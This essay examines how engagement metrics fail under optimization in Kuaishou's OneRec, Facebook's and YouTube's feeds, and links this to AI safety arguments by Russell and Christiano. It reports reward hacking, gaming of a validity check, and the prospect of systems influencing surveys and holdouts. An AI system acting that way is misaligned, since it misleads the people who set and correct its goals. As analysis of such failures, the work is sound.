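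The *OneRec Technical Report* describes an experiment closer to a dose-response test. Kuaishou varied how many videos the system generated before picking the ones with the highest predicted viewing score, which estimates the chance that someone will view a video. The last two columns compare the results with those of the older recommender.

| Videos generated | Predicted viewing score | Time in the app | Number of videos viewed |
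|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.198 | −0.10% | −4.2% |
| 128 | 0.224 | +1.11% | −12.8% |
| 512 | 0.244 | +1.66% | −15.5% |

Searching more videos raised both the score and the time people spent, but the time gained per unit of score fell. Each 0.01 increase in score came with 0.46 percentage points more time when the search went from 32 videos to 128, but only 0.27 when it went from 128 to 512.

Kuaishou then used reinforcement learning to train the system to find videos with high scores. When the model learned from its own latest choices instead of a fixed earlier version's, the score rose by 5.6% but time in the app rose by only 0.04%. The company's engineers blamed an imperfect reward and called the result "slight reward hacking".

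This is good evidence that a proxy can lose its value under stronger optimization, since Kuaishou changed the strength of the search and measured the results. But the predicted score was a proxy for time in the app, which is itself a proxy, and Kuaishou didn't ask whether viewers were glad to have stayed longer.

When Kuaishou didn't filter its output, the same system also showed people more videos from content farms, which mostly repost and clip other people's work. That could mean a stronger optimizer finds more low-quality material that holds attention. Another possible explanation is that the old recommender had filters the new one lacked.

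Other evidence suggests that stronger optimization doesn't always widen the gap. In the 2019 test described earlier, YouTube's larger networks increased both viewing time and survey ratings, possibly because the model also predicted likes, dismissals and ratings. Allen looked at one week of YouTube's most-viewed videos and found none that were anonymous or copied. YouTube optimizes at least as hard as Facebook did, so strong optimization doesn't have to fill a platform's most-viewed list with such material, and the choice of what to optimize for seems to matter more.

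### What the new metrics changed

Most of the revisions fixed the fault they targeted. Ranking by watch time removed the reward for misleading thumbnails but favoured long videos. MSI reduced the advantage of videos that people watched passively, but it then favoured arguments.

Kuaishou's second version of OneRec is a recent example. The first version's reward model was vulnerable to reward hacking, so the engineers replaced its predictions with data on what people did. They compared how long someone watched a video with how long that person usually watched videos of similar length. They counted the top quarter of viewings by this measure as successes and explicit dislikes as failures, and left everything else out of the training.

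The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* says that these signals "directly reflect real user preferences". They do remove errors in predicting behaviour and much of the bias towards long videos. But success still means a long viewing, so a video can count as a success even if the viewer wished they had stopped watching. When Kuaishou sent all of a test group's requests to the new system, likes, comments and similar actions rose by 10% to 29%, while views of newly uploaded videos fell by 45% on Kuaishou and 37% on Kuaishou Lite. The new reward helped viewers find more to react to, but it hurt creators who didn't yet have an audience.

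A correction can also improve only the outputs it checks. After reinforcement learning, more than half of the codes OneRec produced matched no real video. The engineers first rewarded valid codes among the model's five most confident answers out of 128. Those five soon became 100% valid, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell. When the engineers applied the reward to five randomly chosen answers instead, validity across all 128 reached 95%.

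Facebook's lists may have had the same problem. By late 2022, its staff considered the top 20 free of low-quality content, but the top 100 and top 500 still contained some, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Allen discusses. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report, Third Quarter 2022* (2022) calls the company "cautiously optimistic" about its progress. Without earlier figures for the top 500, outsiders can't tell whether Facebook had improved its feed as a whole or mainly the part it published. Allen suggests that Facebook release a random sample of 10,000 views every week, which would be much harder to clean up.

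Even so, several revisions made feeds better by at least one independent measure. When Kuaishou lowered the reward for content-farm videos above a set share, people saw 9.6% fewer of them and spent as much time in the app as before. Facebook reduced misinformation by ignoring angry reactions, with no loss of activity. Whether the total gap shrank depends on how one weighs fewer false posts against more arguments.

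### Does retention keep the proxy honest?

One objection to the whole argument is that people leave a service that wastes their time, so a company that tracks retention will notice when engagement stops reflecting value. Kuaishou does track retention, and *PIT* (2026) names time in the app and LT7, a measure of how often people are active over seven days, as its main measures of success. *Coarse-to-fine Dynamic Uplift Modeling for Real-time Video Recommendation* (2024) says that the company treats a change of about 0.01% in LT7 as significant.

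Retention rose in every test in the first table, so the extra time didn't drive people away within a week. But in the OneRec tests, time grew between 7 and 22 times as much as LT7. So most of the added time came from longer use on days when people opened the app, and retention is weak evidence of whether they wanted it. A week is also too short to detect a slow loss like the one that took two years to appear in Facebook's holdout.

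The need to retain users discourages a company from doing things that make them quit, but not from harming people who aren't users or keeping users who would like to stop. A system can also optimize for retention. The reward that Zou and colleagues designed is higher when a customer returns sooner, whether the customer is satisfied or has something left to finish.

### Failed proxy or conflict of interest?

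Another objection is that engagement never failed, because it was a good proxy for what the company wanted. CBS News reported that Facebook's own research found that engagement "doesn't necessarily mean that a user actually wants to see more of something", but Facebook kept using it. Strongly demoting posts that users called bad for the world reduced sessions, so Facebook chose a weaker demotion. On this view, Facebook put its own interests ahead of its users' interests, and Goodhart's law had little to do with the outcome.

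That is a fair description of many of the cases, but companies also have interests besides engagement. Two people told Roose and colleagues that Facebook applied its demotion of "hate bait" (posts that provoke hateful comments without breaking the rules) only to groups, because policy staff thought a wider version would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge, denied that politics was the reason.

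But optimizing for engagement sometimes failed the company as well. About a year after Facebook adopted MSI, optimizing for it no longer increased sessions. Kuaishou's engineers wanted users to spend more time in the app, but only the score rose. These cases are the clearest evidence for Goodhart's law because the people who chose the proxy missed their own target. They also call for a different remedy, since a company that has missed its own target already has good reason to find a better metric, while one that profits from the gap may need outside pressure.

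### A selected sample

The best-known failures came to light through leaks, lawsuits or apologies, but most of the tests that platforms run will never make the news. A dozen bad outcomes therefore can't show how often optimization goes wrong.

Counting every test would understate how often ranking metrics fail, since most tests only move a button or adjust a notification. Changes to what the ranking maximizes are more relevant and much rarer. Of the metrics used this way, clicks, watch time and meaningful social interactions (MSI) all developed serious faults. But people studied those three partly because the companies had revised them, and a proxy that had worked for ten years without serious problems would attract less attention.

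Selection also affects the favourable evidence, because engineers write papers about models that worked. The admission of reward hacking is therefore more credible, since it appeared in a paper meant to show the system's success. The known failures show that the problem has occurred at several companies. To estimate how often it occurs, researchers would need a full list of a platform's ranking changes, with user surveys from before and after each one.

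### From feeds to advanced AI

Some researchers see social media feeds as an early warning about more capable AI systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm rewarded for clicks can get more of them by changing its users' tastes than by catering to their existing ones, because people with predictable tastes are easier to satisfy. He suggests that this may push people towards more extreme political views.

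In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues more broadly that machine learning helps most with goals people can measure, because it works by trying huge numbers of possibilities and keeping what scores well. He expects that as machine learning improves, measurable goals such as profit or reported satisfaction will diverge further from what people wanted them to stand for, until society finds it hard to change course. Feeds are a natural example of his argument, though it doesn't depend on them.

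Russell's claim about changing users has the weaker support. Simulations by Carroll, Russell and colleagues show that a recommender could change its users, but not that any real feed did. Most feeds in 2019 ranked items largely by predictions of a user's immediate reactions. As Curmei and colleagues noted, audits haven't found the strong polarization that such models predict. The shift in opinions on X may have come from the activists its algorithm promoted, rather than from any benefit to the algorithm of making users more predictable.

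Christiano's mechanism fits the record better. In Kuaishou's tests, the gap between a score and its target grew as the search intensified, and Facebook's executives judged proposed fixes by the metric that needed fixing. The technical resemblance has also grown since 2019. OneRec learns from a reward model using a modified reinforcement-learning method developed for language models, and its engineers use the same term, reward hacking, when it goes wrong.

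Several features of feeds don't carry over so easily. A recommender is a weak optimizer in that it can only choose among videos people have already made. It can't anticipate that engineers will change its reward, and it can't hide a fault from them. The harm also built up over months or years, which gave people time to notice it and revise the metric. The ranking systems at YouTube and Facebook didn't resist when the companies made these revisions.

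Sceptics can therefore read this history as reassuring, since companies found many of the faults and corrected some without a disaster. Those who share Christiano's concern can answer that the corrections depended on evidence from outside the metric, such as surveys and holdouts, which a more capable system might also learn to influence. Slow feedback can also hide a problem, as it did in Facebook's holdout, and a faster-acting system could do much more harm in the meantime.

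Greater capability might also make proxies better. Early recommenders used only clicks and viewing time, whereas a current language model can assess a video's content and follow a written request. That would help most where a proxy failed because the system couldn't distinguish good items from bad ones, and much less where the company knew the difference and preferred the engagement.
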